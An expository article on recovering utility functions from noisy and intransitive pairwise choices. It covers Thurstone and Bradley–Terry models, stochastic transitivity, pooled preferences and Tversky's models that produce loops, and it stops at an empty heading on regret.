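# Intransitive and noisy preferences, and what they do to an inferred utility function

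## How choices are turned into a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each option in a set, with higher numbers for the options a person likes better. Economists use utility functions to describe consumers, psychologists use them to measure attitudes, and AI developers fit them to people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Researchers can't observe the numbers directly, so they infer them from choices, usually between two options at a time. This is easy when the choices fit a single order, but often they don't. A person may answer the same question differently on different days, or pick A over B, B over C and then C over A, which is called a loop (or preference cycle). Standard fitting methods still return a number for every option, called a recovered utility. How far to trust that number depends on the assumptions used to infer it from the choices.

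### Order

In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) treat a person's preferences as answers to a long questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, the person reports preferring x, preferring y, or finding them equally desirable. If the person prefers x or finds them equally desirable, x is at least as good as y, written x ≽ y. The relation ≽ is complete if every pair has an answer, and transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z always imply x ≽ z. Economists call ≽ a preference relation only if it has both properties.

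Both properties matter because of a theorem stated in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* and many other places. On a finite set of options, a utility function u with u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y exists if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. To construct u from such a relation, let u(x) be the number of options that x is at least as good as, including x itself. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is also at least as good as every option counted for y, so u(x) ≥ u(y). If instead the person strictly prefers y to x, then y's count includes every option counted for x, plus y itself, which x's count omits, so u(y) > u(x). Completeness guarantees that one of these two cases holds for every pair.

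The other direction is quicker still. Any two numbers are comparable, and "greater than or equal to" is transitive, so preferences that come from numbers must be complete and transitive too. Three answers are enough to break this. Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, gives the example of someone who takes x over y, y over z, and z over x. If each choice expresses a strict preference, the utility of x would have to be greater than itself. (A person who is indifferent among all three could produce the same pattern by picking arbitrarily, which is one good reason to ask each question more than once.)

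The theorem guarantees only an ordinal utility function, one that records the order of a person's preferences and nothing else. For someone who likes a best, b and c equally, and d least, Osborne and Rubinstein offer the utilities 5, −1, −1 and −17, but 3, 2, 2 and 1 would serve just as well, as would any other numbers in the same order. They also describe a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats and a visitor who cares first about sitting far back and only then about sitting to the left. Numbering the seats from worst to best gives a valid utility function from 1 to 2,000. Moving one seat to the left adds 1, and so does moving from the best seat in one row to the worst seat in the row behind, although the visitor puts rows before everything else, so the size of a difference in utility has no meaning.

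Many uses of utility require the sizes of the gaps between values to be meaningful. Weighing a small chance of a great benefit against a certain modest one, for example, requires more than an order. It requires an interval scale, on which equal gaps represent equal differences in the quantity measured. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates this with temperature, where 43°C is as much hotter than 41°C as 29°C is than 27°C. Only the zero point and the size of the unit are set by convention, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

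### Gaps from lotteries

The classical way to make the gaps between utilities meaningful comes from Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The worst option has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. The utility of any other option is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between having that option for certain and a lottery with chance p of the best and 1 − p of the worst. If preferences over lotteries also meet two further conditions (continuity and independence), the person ranks all lotteries by their average utility, and the gaps have a definite meaning in terms of risk. In practice, sorting 1,000 options from worst to best takes at least about 8,500 pairwise questions, and finding each p to within a percentage point by repeatedly halving the range takes some 7,000 more. A person who slips once in a hundred answers would make about 85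 mistakes in the sorting alone. An efficient sort never repeats a question, so these mistakes stay hidden, and one wrong answer early in a halving search discards the half of the range containing the right value.

### Gaps from noise

Another approach starts from the inconsistent choices themselves. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that a judge who compares the same two handwriting specimens several times does not always favour the same one. He inferred that the impression a specimen makes must fluctuate. These fluctuations will seldom reverse the judge's choice when the specimens differ greatly in quality, but will often do so when they are close. So the choice probability, meaning how often the judge picks one specimen over the other in repeated trials, gives information about how much they differ in quality.

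To make this exact, suppose that on each occasion option A makes an impression equal to its utility u_A plus a random error, and likewise for B. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The person picks whichever option makes the better impression at that moment. The difference between the two impressions is then also normal, with mean u_A − u_B and standard deviation √2·σ, because the variances of independent errors add. A wins whenever this difference is positive, and so

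P(A over B) = Φ((u_A − u_B) / (√2·σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given point. Running the formula backwards turns an observed frequency into a gap. Thurstone took σ as the unit and wrote the gap as 1.4142 times the normal score of the observed proportion.

This is the simplest of five cases in the paper, and Thurstone recommended it only for fairly coarse work. The general law has a separate σ for each option and a correlation r between the two errors, so √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2r·σ_A·σ_B) replaces √2·σ. The errors may be correlated because a judge in a generous mood overrates both specimens. But if every pair could have its own correlation, there would always be more unknowns than equations, so the problem could not be solved. Some assumption about the noise has to come from outside the data. The usual assumption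 is that the noise is equal for every pair, which fails when some comparisons are harder than others.

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) analyzes a survey that asked 303 students in Vienna where they would rather spend a semester abroad, pairing six universities in all fifteen possible ways. Cattelan counted each "no preference" as half a choice for either side, set the utility of Stockholm, the least popular university, to zero, and used the standard deviation of the difference in utility as the unit. London came out at 0.98, Paris at 0.56 and Milan at 0.24. The gap between London and Paris implies that London wins Φ(0.42), or 66%, of their comparisons, which matches its actual share. The fitted and actual shares also match for London against Milan, at 77%, and are close for London against Stockholm, at 84% fitted and 86% actual. This agreement is not automatic, because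 the model has only five free numbers to fit fifteen shares.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most current work replaces the normal curve with the logistic one:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B))).

The Bradley–Terry model makes it easy to recover utility differences from choice probabilities. If p is the probability of choosing A over B, the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), equals u_A − u_B, which is zero when the choices split evenly. The model can be derived by adding errors to the utilities, drawn from an extreme-value distribution instead of a normal one. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*).

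| How often A wins | Gap u_A − u_B, Bradley–Terry | Gap u_A − u_B, Thurstone with σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 73% | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 88% | 1.99 | 1.66 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.33 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.29 |

A 55% majority thus corresponds to a gap of about 0.2, 73% to a gap of 1, and 95% to a gap of 2.9. Going from 95% to 99% adds more to the gap than going from 50% to 80%. The two models also diverge near 100%, but their gaps are close to proportional over the middle of the range, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the fitted models are usually very similar.

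Because log odds are differences in utility, they must add up along a chain of options. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each utility gap is about 1, so the gap from A to C must be about 2 and A must beat C 88% of the time. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1955 that, conversely, the Bradley–Terry model follows if the odds multiply along every chain. This condition is much stronger than transitivity, which requires only that A beat C more than half the time. Real choice frequencies rarely meet it exactly, if only because samples are finite, so an analyst looks for the utilities that come closest to matching them.

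"Closest" normally means maximum likelihood. Write n_AB for the number of times the person chose A over B. If the choices are independent of one another, the logarithm of the probability of the whole record is

log L(u) = −Σ n_AB · ln(1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B))),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs, so that B's wins over A have a term of their own. The fitted utilities are the ones that make this as large as possible. At the maximum, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A computer finds the solution easily, and nothing in the calculation requires error-free answers or a record free of loops.

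Developers of language models use the same formula on a far larger scale. A reward model is a neural network that scores a model's answers, and developers train it on human judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe Bradley–Terry as the predominant approach. Each judgement consists of a prompt x, the preferred answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻, and it contributes the loss

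ln(1 + e^(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))),

where r is the network's score. Making the total loss small is the same thing as making the likelihood above large. The one real difference is that the network computes its scores from the text, and can therefore also score answers that nobody has compared.

### The zero point and the unit

These formulas use only the differences between utilities. Adding 10 to every utility changes no choice probability, so the choices fix the utilities only up to an added constant. Analysts choose that constant by convention, either making the utilities sum to zero or setting one option's utility to zero, as Cattelan did with Stockholm. The resulting utilities don't show whether a person likes or dislikes the options overall. Cattelan points out that two people can give identical answers even if one likes every option and the other dislikes them all.

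The gaps between recovered utilities are measured in units of noise. Thurstone's formula contains the gap only as a ratio to σ, so doubling every utility and doubling the noise leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Bradley–Terry contains the same ratio, with the noise scale set to 1. In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone proposed the spread of one option's impressions as the natural unit for psychology. But with noise as the unit, the recovered numbers change when the noise does. Suppose a group of people become tired or hurried and everyone's noise doubles, while what they value stays the same. Under Bradley–Terry, a 95% majority falls to 81%, a 73% majority falls to 62%, and every recovered gap halves. The ratios between gaps don't change, so within one set of choices the scale is still an interval scale, provided the noise is equal across pairs. Comparing one person's gaps with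 another's, or one language model's with another's, is not safe without an independent estimate of how noisy each of them is.

Removing all the noise does not help either. If a person always picks A over B, and no chain of other choices ranks B above A, the likelihood keeps rising as the two utilities move apart, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Hamilton and colleagues show that the estimates are finite exactly when, however one splits the options into two groups, each group has an option that was chosen at least once over an option in the other. A perfectly consistent person's choices never meet this condition, so the method recovers the order of their preferences but not the size of the gaps.

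The utility gaps inferred from noise need not match those inferred from lotteries. Someone offered $10 or $11 will take the $11 practically every time, which on its own implies an enormous gap in units of noise. But the same person's choices about lotteries between nothing and $1,000 will give the two amounts almost the same utility.

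## What it means for a choice to be noisy

Thurstone's model and Bradley–Terry both estimate a utility gap from how often a person's choices vary, so the inferred gap depends on why they vary. Someone who picks A over B nine times in ten might have slipped once, might find the two options hard to compare, or might have preferred B on one occasion. Each explanation has its own formal model. *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk* (Wilcox, 2008) compares five models of noise in choices between gambles, and the comparison suggests that the model of noise may matter more for predicting choices than the theory of utility used with it.

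### Four accounts of noise

In what follows, P(A,B) stands for the probability that a person offered A and B picks A, so that P(A,B) + P(B,A) = 1.

The simplest account is the occasional slip. The person has one fixed order of preference, but on any question about A and B there is some chance e_AB of picking the wrong option through a misreading, a stray click or a lapse of attention:

P(A,B) = 1 − e_AB if the person prefers A, and e_AB if the person prefers B.

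Economists call this a trembling-hand model. In its simplest version, the slip rate is the same for every pair, so choice frequencies contain no information about the size of any utility gap. A person with a 10% slip rate picks $20 over $10 in 90% of trials, and $1,000 over $10 just as often. Fitting Bradley–Terry to either pair alone would give a utility gap of 2.2.

A different account puts the noise in the options, as Thurstone's model and Bradley–Terry do by adding a random error ε to each utility:

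P(A,B) = Pr(u_A + ε_A > u_B + ε_B).

Here the frequencies do contain information about the size of the gaps.

The noise may instead belong to the comparison. In that case every pair has its own error, which acts on the difference between the two utilities:

P(A,B) = Pr(u_A − u_B + ε_AB > 0).

Most work on this account uses a special case in which all pairs share one symmetric S-shaped curve F (Φ or the logistic curve, for instance), stretched by a different amount for each pair:

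P(A,B) = F((u_A − u_B) / c(A,B)).

The number c(A,B) is the comparison difficulty of the pair, meaning how hard it is to see which option is better, separate from the difference in their values. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, gives the example of a newly hired assistant professor buying a laptop. Two laptops that differ only in colour are easy to compare. Two from different brands, with different operating systems, speeds and amounts of storage, are much harder to compare, and the professor's choices between them will be more random even if one is a much better buy. Under this account, a 60% share for A doesn't by itself show whether the difference in value is small, or large but hard to see.

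The last account involves no mistakes at all. On each occasion the person has a complete and consistent ranking of the options and chooses by it, but the ranking changes from one occasion to the next. This is a mixture of orderings. If π(r) is the share of occasions on which ranking r applies, then

P(A,B) = Σ π(r), summed over the rankings r that place A above B.

Someone who wants coffee every morning and wine every evening has preferences that change with the occasion. When choices vary for this reason, a 90% share for A means that A is the better option on 90% of occasions. The share doesn't show how much better A is on those occasions, or how much the person would lose by getting A on the others.

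If the errors on the options may have any joint distribution, noise in the options and mixtures of orderings produce exactly the same choice probabilities. Block and Marschak published this result in 1960, and Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) recall it in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*. This is because each draw of the errors gives every option a number, and those numbers rank the options. Conversely, any ranking can be written as a set of numbers.

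Slips at a constant rate can also be described as a mixture of rankings. A person who slips on 10% of questions has the same choice probabilities as one who follows a ranking on 90% of occasions and its exact reverse on the other 10%. So the choice frequencies for each pair can't distinguish accidental minority answers from sincere ones.

Timing sometimes can. In the true-and-error model, which Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, applies to choices between gambles, people may differ in their true preferences, and everyone also slips. For a single pair this gives

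P(A,B) = q_AB(1 − e_AB) + (1 − q_AB)e_AB,

where q_AB is the share of people who truly prefer A. The model assumes that each person's true preferences stay the same throughout a session, while slips strike each question independently. If so, a person who answers the same question twice in one session will give conflicting answers with probability 2e(1 − e), whichever option they prefer. Conflicts on 18% of repeated questions would thus imply a slip rate of 10%, and with e known the formula above gives q. The whole method depends on preferences not changing during the session.

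### Loops by chance

Three options make three pairs, and each pair has two possible answers, so there are eight possible sets of answers. Six of them fit a ranking. The other two are loops: A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse. A person who chooses from each pair by flipping a coin produces a loop with probability 1/4.

Loops still occur with much less noise than that. Suppose someone's true order is A, B, C and they slip on 10% of questions. The loop A over B, B over C, C over A requires one slip, on the question about A and C, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. The opposite loop requires two slips, so its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The total probability of a loop is therefore 9%. For a slip rate of e, the total is e(1 − e), which rises to 1/4 as e approaches one half.

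The number of loops grows quickly with the number of options. Ten options make 45 pairs but 120 sets of three, so one pass through all the pairs with a 10% slip rate will produce about eleven loops on average, from four or five slips. The number of loops is also a poor guide to the number of slips. *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, illustrates this with someone who prefers the larger of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If they choose 0 over 2, there is one loop, which runs through 1. If they choose 0 over 101, there are 100 loops, one for each number in between. In both cases, changing one answer would make the whole set consistent.

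A surplus of loops in one direction isn't by itself evidence against a transitive order, although some researchers have taken it as a sign that the underlying preferences really loop. In the example above, one direction is nine times as common as the other, and the true order is transitive. The surplus is evidence against Bradley–Terry, which predicts that the two directions are equally likely. If A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time and A beats C 88% of the time, each direction has a probability of about 6.4%. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, note that this equality holds for every set of three options under Bradley–Terry, and that it characterizes the model as long as no choice is certain.

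Repeating the questions makes loops less likely unless the person is indifferent. If the person with the 10% slip rate answers each question three times and the analyst keeps the majority answer, the chance of a loop falls from 9% to 2.7%. With five answers per question, it falls below 1%. If the person is indifferent, the majority answer to each question is still a coin flip, so a quarter of all sets of three will loop for any odd number of answers. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that choice probabilities near one half are particularly prone to artificial majority loops for this reason.

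A repeated loop is stronger evidence of intransitive preferences than a single one. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being a slip, the more common of the two loops appears in one pass through the three questions 8.1% of the time, but in two consecutive passes only 0.7% of the time.

### Transitivity for probabilities

Since even a person with a perfect order will sometimes produce a loop, ordinary transitivity is too strict a standard for individual answers. The usual remedy is to restate it for choice probabilities, and this can be done in three ways. Take any three options, labelled so that P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least 1/2. Then

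- weak stochastic transitivity requires P(A,C) ≥ 1/2;
- moderate stochastic transitivity requires P(A,C) to be at least as large as the smaller of P(A,B) and P(B,C);
- strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A,C) to be at least as large as the larger of the two.

He and Natenzon treat exact ties slightly more strictly, but no finite set of data could reveal the difference. In the table, P(A,B) = 0.6 and P(B,C) = 0.8, while P(A,C) varies.

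| P(A,C) | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| 0.55 | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| 0.70 | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| 0.82 | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| 0.857 | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Bradley–Terry allows only one value for the third probability, because its odds must equal the product of the other two. Here the product is 1.5 times 4, which gives odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.857. The three forms of transitivity each allow a range of values. Three probabilities picked at random between 0 and 1 satisfy the weak form 75% of the time, the moderate form 50% and the strong form 25%.

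For higher utility to mean winning more often than not, choices must satisfy at least the weak form. As He and Natenzon point out, the weak form allows A to beat C only 51% of the time even if A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time. The moderate form would require A to beat C at least 95% of the time.

Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* that passing the usual tests may only mean that there was too little data, because they start from the hypothesis that weak transitivity holds and check for evidence against it. Toyoda's test starts from the hypothesis that weak transitivity fails, so rejecting that hypothesis is positive evidence for weak transitivity.

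### Which noise implies which form

If the noise on the options is independent and equal, choices satisfy the strong form of stochastic transitivity. The utility gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, so it is at least as large as either, and with equal noise a larger gap can't produce a more even split. The same holds for any model in which a choice probability depends only on the two options' utilities.

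Strong transitivity may be too strict, as illustrated by a story that He and Natenzon trace to the statistician L. J. Savage. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child is then offered a second bicycle, identical to the first except for a bell. The child would always pick the bicycle with the bell over the plain one, yet still can't decide between it and the pony. If P(bell, plain) = 1 and P(plain, pony) = 1/2, strong transitivity requires P(bell, pony) = 1, so adding the bell would have to make the child always choose the bicycle over the pony. Moderate transitivity requires only that P(bell, pony) be at least 1/2. Experiments have often found violations of strong transitivity that follow this pattern.

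Noise that differs between pairs can describe the child, since two bicycles are easier to compare than a bicycle and a pony. What it implies depends on how the comparison difficulties are related. Suppose they behave like distances, so that c(A,C) is never more than c(A,B) + c(B,C). If u_A ≥ u_B ≥ u_C, the ratio (u_A − u_C)/c(A,C), which determines P(A,C), is then at least

[(u_A − u_B) + (u_B − u_C)] / [c(A,B) + c(B,C)].

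Adding two fractions' numerators and denominators in this way always gives a value between the two fractions, so P(A,C) can't fall below the smaller of P(A,B) and P(B,C). This condition is the moderate form. He and Natenzon also proved the converse, that any choice probabilities on a finite set of options that satisfy their version of the moderate form fit some model of this kind. Thurstone's general law, with its unequal and correlated normal errors, is one such model. Its distance is the standard deviation of the difference between two impressions.

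If the difficulties can take any values, only the weak form still holds. A and C may be so hard to compare that the choice between them is almost even, however large the gap. But A will still be chosen at least half the time, because the errors are symmetric.

Skewed errors can make a person choose the lower-utility option most of the time, even if the errors average zero. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an example with utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C. The error on the comparison of A with C averages zero, but it is strongly negative in two thirds of trials and even more strongly positive in the rest, so the person picks C over A two thirds of the time. They also pick A over B, and B over C, two thirds of the time. The majority choices therefore form a loop, although the utilities rank A above B and B above C.

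### Rankings that change

Regenwetter and colleagues use a story about two academic advisors to distinguish preferences that vary from preferences that loop. Each time Jim, a student, meets his advisor, he offers her a choice between two of three meeting places: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A 20 times each. Jim concludes that her preferences loop and considers moving to Bob's advisor, who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90%, and A over C 70%.

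Jim's advisor explains that she always picks the place closer to where she has just taught. On Mondays she teaches next to the alumni center, and the order by distance is A, B, C. On Wednesdays she is next to the library, and it is B, C, A. On Fridays she is across the street from the coffee shop, and it is C, A, B. Two of the three orders put A before B, two put B before C, and two put C before A. She therefore chooses A over B with probability 2/3, B over C with probability 2/3, and A over C with probability 1/3. These probabilities violate even weak stochastic transitivity, although every choice came from a consistent ranking.

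Bob's advisor satisfies weak transitivity, but his choices cannot have come from changing rankings. If he were choosing by distance, B would be closer than A on 10% of days and C closer than B on 10% of days. On the remaining days, at least 80% of the total, the order would be A, B, C, so he would pick A over C at least 80% of the time. He picks A over C only 70% of the time.

The same reasoning works for any mixture of orderings. The rankings that put A above B and B above C must also put A above C, so P(A,C) is at least 1 − P(B,A) − P(C,B). Rearranging this gives the triangle inequality:

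P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1.

The inequality must hold for any three options in any order. The left-hand side is exactly 1 for Jim's advisor, the most a mixture can reach, and 1.1 for Bob's advisor. The limit also follows from counting preferences around the loop "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Any single ranking contains one or two of these, so for a mixture of rankings P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) must lie between 1 and 2.

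With up to five options, a mixture only has to satisfy the triangle inequalities. With more options, further conditions apply, and some of them can fail even if strong transitivity holds. Si describes seven options in a row, where choices between options one or two places apart are nearly even and choices between options further apart are nearly certain. No mixture can produce this pattern, because about half the rankings would have to reverse each close pair while almost all of them agreed on the distant pairs.

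Regenwetter and colleagues remark that only the rationality of Bob's advisor can be in doubt. This is true if preferences vary and nobody makes mistakes, but mistakes could also explain the advisor's choices. Suppose he always ranks A above B and B above C, but chooses wrongly on 10% of the questions about A and B, 10% of those about B and C, and 30% of those about A and C. These error rates produce exactly his choice probabilities. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues make the same point with error rates of 5%, 5% and 25%, for which the left-hand side of the triangle inequality is 1.15. A violation of the inequality therefore rules out a pure mixture of orderings, but not a person with transitive preferences who finds some questions harder than others.

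The next table summarizes these results. "Yes" means the account guarantees the condition for every set of three options, and "no" means it allows violations. All slip rates are below one half.

| Account of noise | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips, same rate for every pair | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Slips, rate differs between pairs | yes | no | no | no |
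| Option noise, independent and equal | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Option noise, normal but unequal or correlated | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Pair noise, symmetric, difficulty like a distance | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Pair noise, symmetric, any difficulty | yes | no | no | no |
| Pair noise, skewed | no | no | no | no |
| Mixture of orderings | no | no | no | yes |

### One person over time, or many people at once

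In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet described a voting paradox with the same three rankings as the example of Jim's advisor. One voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a loop, although no voter's do. Replacing the three voters with Monday, Wednesday and Friday gives the advisor's case. The same formula for a mixture of orderings applies to both cases, where π(r) is the share of voters who hold ranking r or the share of days on which one person holds it.

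This matters for any data set that pools many people's answers. As Si points out, a 60% share for A could mean that everybody picks A with probability 0.6, or that 60% of people always pick A and the others never do. Bradley–Terry returns a gap of 0.41 in both cases. The gap fairly describes each person's choices in the first case, but it describes nobody's in the second, where each person always makes the same choice and the gap measures only how the group divides.

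Pooling can also imitate comparison difficulty. In an experiment on snacks that Si reanalyzed, KitKat beat M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's beat fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat beat fruit snacks 61% of the time. Strong transitivity would require at least 84% for the last pair. One explanation is that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, much like the bicycle and the pony. But a population that never hesitates would produce the same figures:

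| Ranking, best to worst | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

The rows that put KitKat above M&M's add up to 84%, which matches the pooled figure, and the other two shares match as well. The pooled figures are also consistent with a population in which everyone has the same tastes and finds some pairs hard to compare. Asking each person the same questions repeatedly could distinguish the two populations, because nobody in the first would ever change an answer.

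Pooling people's choices can hide loops as well as create them. Birnbaum describes a group in which a third of people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, another third have the opposite loop, and the last third have the order A, B, C. Across the whole group, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with two thirds of the choices. These shares satisfy the weak and strong forms of transitivity and the triangle inequality. A Bradley–Terry fit to them would rank the options A, B, C, an order that only a third of the group holds.

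## Decision procedures that produce loops

Some procedures for comparing two options can produce loops even when a person has fixed tastes and makes no mistakes. The person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and makes the same choices every time the questions are repeated.

### Steps too small to notice

Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, questioned the usual assumption that indifference is transitive. His example is a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The person compares 401 cups, the first with one cube and each of the others with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. Nobody can taste a hundredth of a cube, so the person is indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, they would be indifferent between the first cup and the last, which has five cubes, yet they prefer the first.

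Because "at least as good as" isn't transitive here, no utility function can represent this person's answers in the usual way. Luce's alternative is called a semiorder. Each option still has a number f(x), but there is also a fixed threshold σ, and the person prefers x to y exactly when

f(x) > f(y) + σ.

If neither number exceeds the other by more than σ, the person is indifferent. With a threshold of a tenth of a cube, our coffee drinker is indifferent between cups up to ten steps apart and prefers the less sweet one when they are further apart.

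A semiorder never produces a loop of strict preferences. If x exceeds y by more than σ, and y exceeds z by more than σ, then x exceeds z by more than 2σ. Loops appear only when the person has to pick one of two options they can't tell apart. Suppose they must choose between cups 0, 8 and 16, two at a time. They always pick 0 over 16 but guess on the other two pairs, so a quarter of the time they pick 8 over 0 and 16 over 8, which completes a loop. If a second attribute leads them to make those two choices consistently instead of guessing, the loop happens every time.

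### Adding a tie-breaker

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky imagines an employer who follows such a rule. The employer cares much more about intelligence than about experience, but ignores differences of 3 IQ points or less because the scores are not perfectly reliable. If two applicants differ by more than that, the employer picks the one with the higher score, and otherwise the more experienced one. The following three applicants have the same pattern of scores as Tversky's.

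| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 6 |
| B | 123 | 4 |
| C | 126 | 2 |

A and B are only 3 points apart, so the employer goes by experience and picks A. B and C are also 3 points apart, so the employer goes by experience again and picks B. But C is 6 points ahead of A, which is over the threshold, so the employer picks C over A. These choices form a loop even though the employer made no mistake in any of the three comparisons.

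This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" means that the attributes are compared in order of importance, as letters are compared in order when sorting words for a dictionary, and a later attribute matters only if the earlier ones haven't settled the choice. Without the threshold there would be no loops. The cinema visitor who puts rows before everything else uses a lexicographic rule with no threshold, and still has a utility function.

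But a rule with no threshold is very rigid. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, give the example of a house buyer who cares most about price. The rule would have this buyer turn down a much better neighbourhood to save a few dollars, which hardly anyone would do. Ignoring small differences in price avoids this, but small differences can add up to large ones. In Tversky's example, a buyer means to get the simplest version of a car for $2,089. Power steering brings the price to $2,167, which seems a negligible difference. A good radio for $47 and power brakes for $64 seem negligible too, and the buyer keeps adding extras until the car costs $2,593. The buyer may well then prefer the simplest car to the fully equipped one, because the extras together are not worth $504.

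If the employer compares two applicants and then compares the winner with the third, the outcome depends on the order, because whoever is left out of the first comparison wins. C gets the job if the employer starts with A and B, A if the employer starts with B and C, and B if the employer starts with A and C. Manzini and Mariotti avoid this dependence on order by applying the rule to all the applicants at once. The employer first drops everyone who is more than 3 points behind the best score, which removes A, and then chooses the more experienced of the other two, which is B. This gives a definite answer for any set of applicants, but the choices still can't come from a utility function, since the employer chooses B from all three and A from A and B alone.

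### Curved and straight differences

The lexicographic semiorder discards information: when C meets B, the employer pays no attention to C's higher IQ. Loops don't require this, as Tversky showed with a more general rule called the additive difference model. Suppose the options have n attributes, that x_i is the level of attribute i in option x, and that u_i(x_i) is how much the person values that level. The person prefers x to y when

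Σ φ_i(u_i(x_i) − u_i(y_i)) > 0.

Each φ_i is a continuous, increasing function that converts a difference on one attribute into an advantage or disadvantage. Swapping the two options reverses only the sign, so φ_i(−d) = −φ_i(d). The lexicographic semiorder is a limiting case in which φ for the most important attribute is zero up to the threshold and then jumps.

If every φ_i is a straight line through zero, φ_i(d) = t_i·d, the sum can be rearranged into

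Σ t_i·u_i(x_i) − Σ t_i·u_i(y_i).

This is the utility of x minus the utility of y, so there can be no loops. Suppose the employer counts 3 points of advantage for each IQ point and 6 for each year of experience. A then beats B by 12 − 9 = 3, B beats C by the same amount, and A beats C by 24 − 18 = 6.

Now let the employer square the IQ difference, so that large differences count disproportionately, and keep 6 points for each year of experience.

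| Comparison | IQ | Experience | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | −9 | +12 | +3 | A |
| B against C | −9 | +12 | +3 | B |
| A against C | −36 | +24 | −12 | C |

The employer now uses every piece of information in every comparison, and the choices still loop. Each of the two 3-point IQ gaps carries a penalty of 9, but the single 6-point gap carries a penalty of 36. A gap in experience counts the same in total whether it comes in one step or two.

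Tversky proved that the condition for transitivity depends on the number of attributes. With one attribute, the model is always transitive. With two, it is transitive if and only if both attributes have the same curve apart from a change of unit, meaning that φ_1(d) = φ_2(t·d) for some positive t. The person then prefers x when φ_2(t·d_1) > φ_2(−d_2), where d_1 and d_2 are the differences on the two attributes. Because φ_2 is increasing, this is the same as t·d_1 + d_2 > 0, so the choice doesn't depend on the curve's shape. With three or more attributes, the model has to add two curved terms before comparing them with the third, so the shape does matter. The model is then transitive only if every φ_i is a straight line.

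Three flats with ratings from 1 to 3 show how a shared curve leads to loops.

| Flat | Location | Size | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In every comparison, one flat is ahead by 2 on one attribute and behind by 1 on the other two. If the person adds the differences with equal weight, all three comparisons are ties. If the person squares the differences first, the large advantage outweighs the two small ones by 4 to 2, and the choices are X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. If the person takes square roots instead, the two small advantages win by 2 to 1.41 and the loop reverses. It also reverses if the person picks the flat that is better on more attributes, which is Condorcet's paradox with attributes in place of voters.

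The theorem guarantees only that loops exist somewhere among the possible options. They occur where the advantages on different attributes nearly balance, and Tversky warned that they may be very hard to find without knowing the shape of the curves. The theorem also applies to noisy choices if there are at least three attributes and the probability of choosing x over y rises with the sum in the model, as in Bradley–Terry. The choices then satisfy strong stochastic transitivity if all the φ_i are straight, but violate even weak stochastic transitivity for some set of options if any φ_i is curved.

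### Regret

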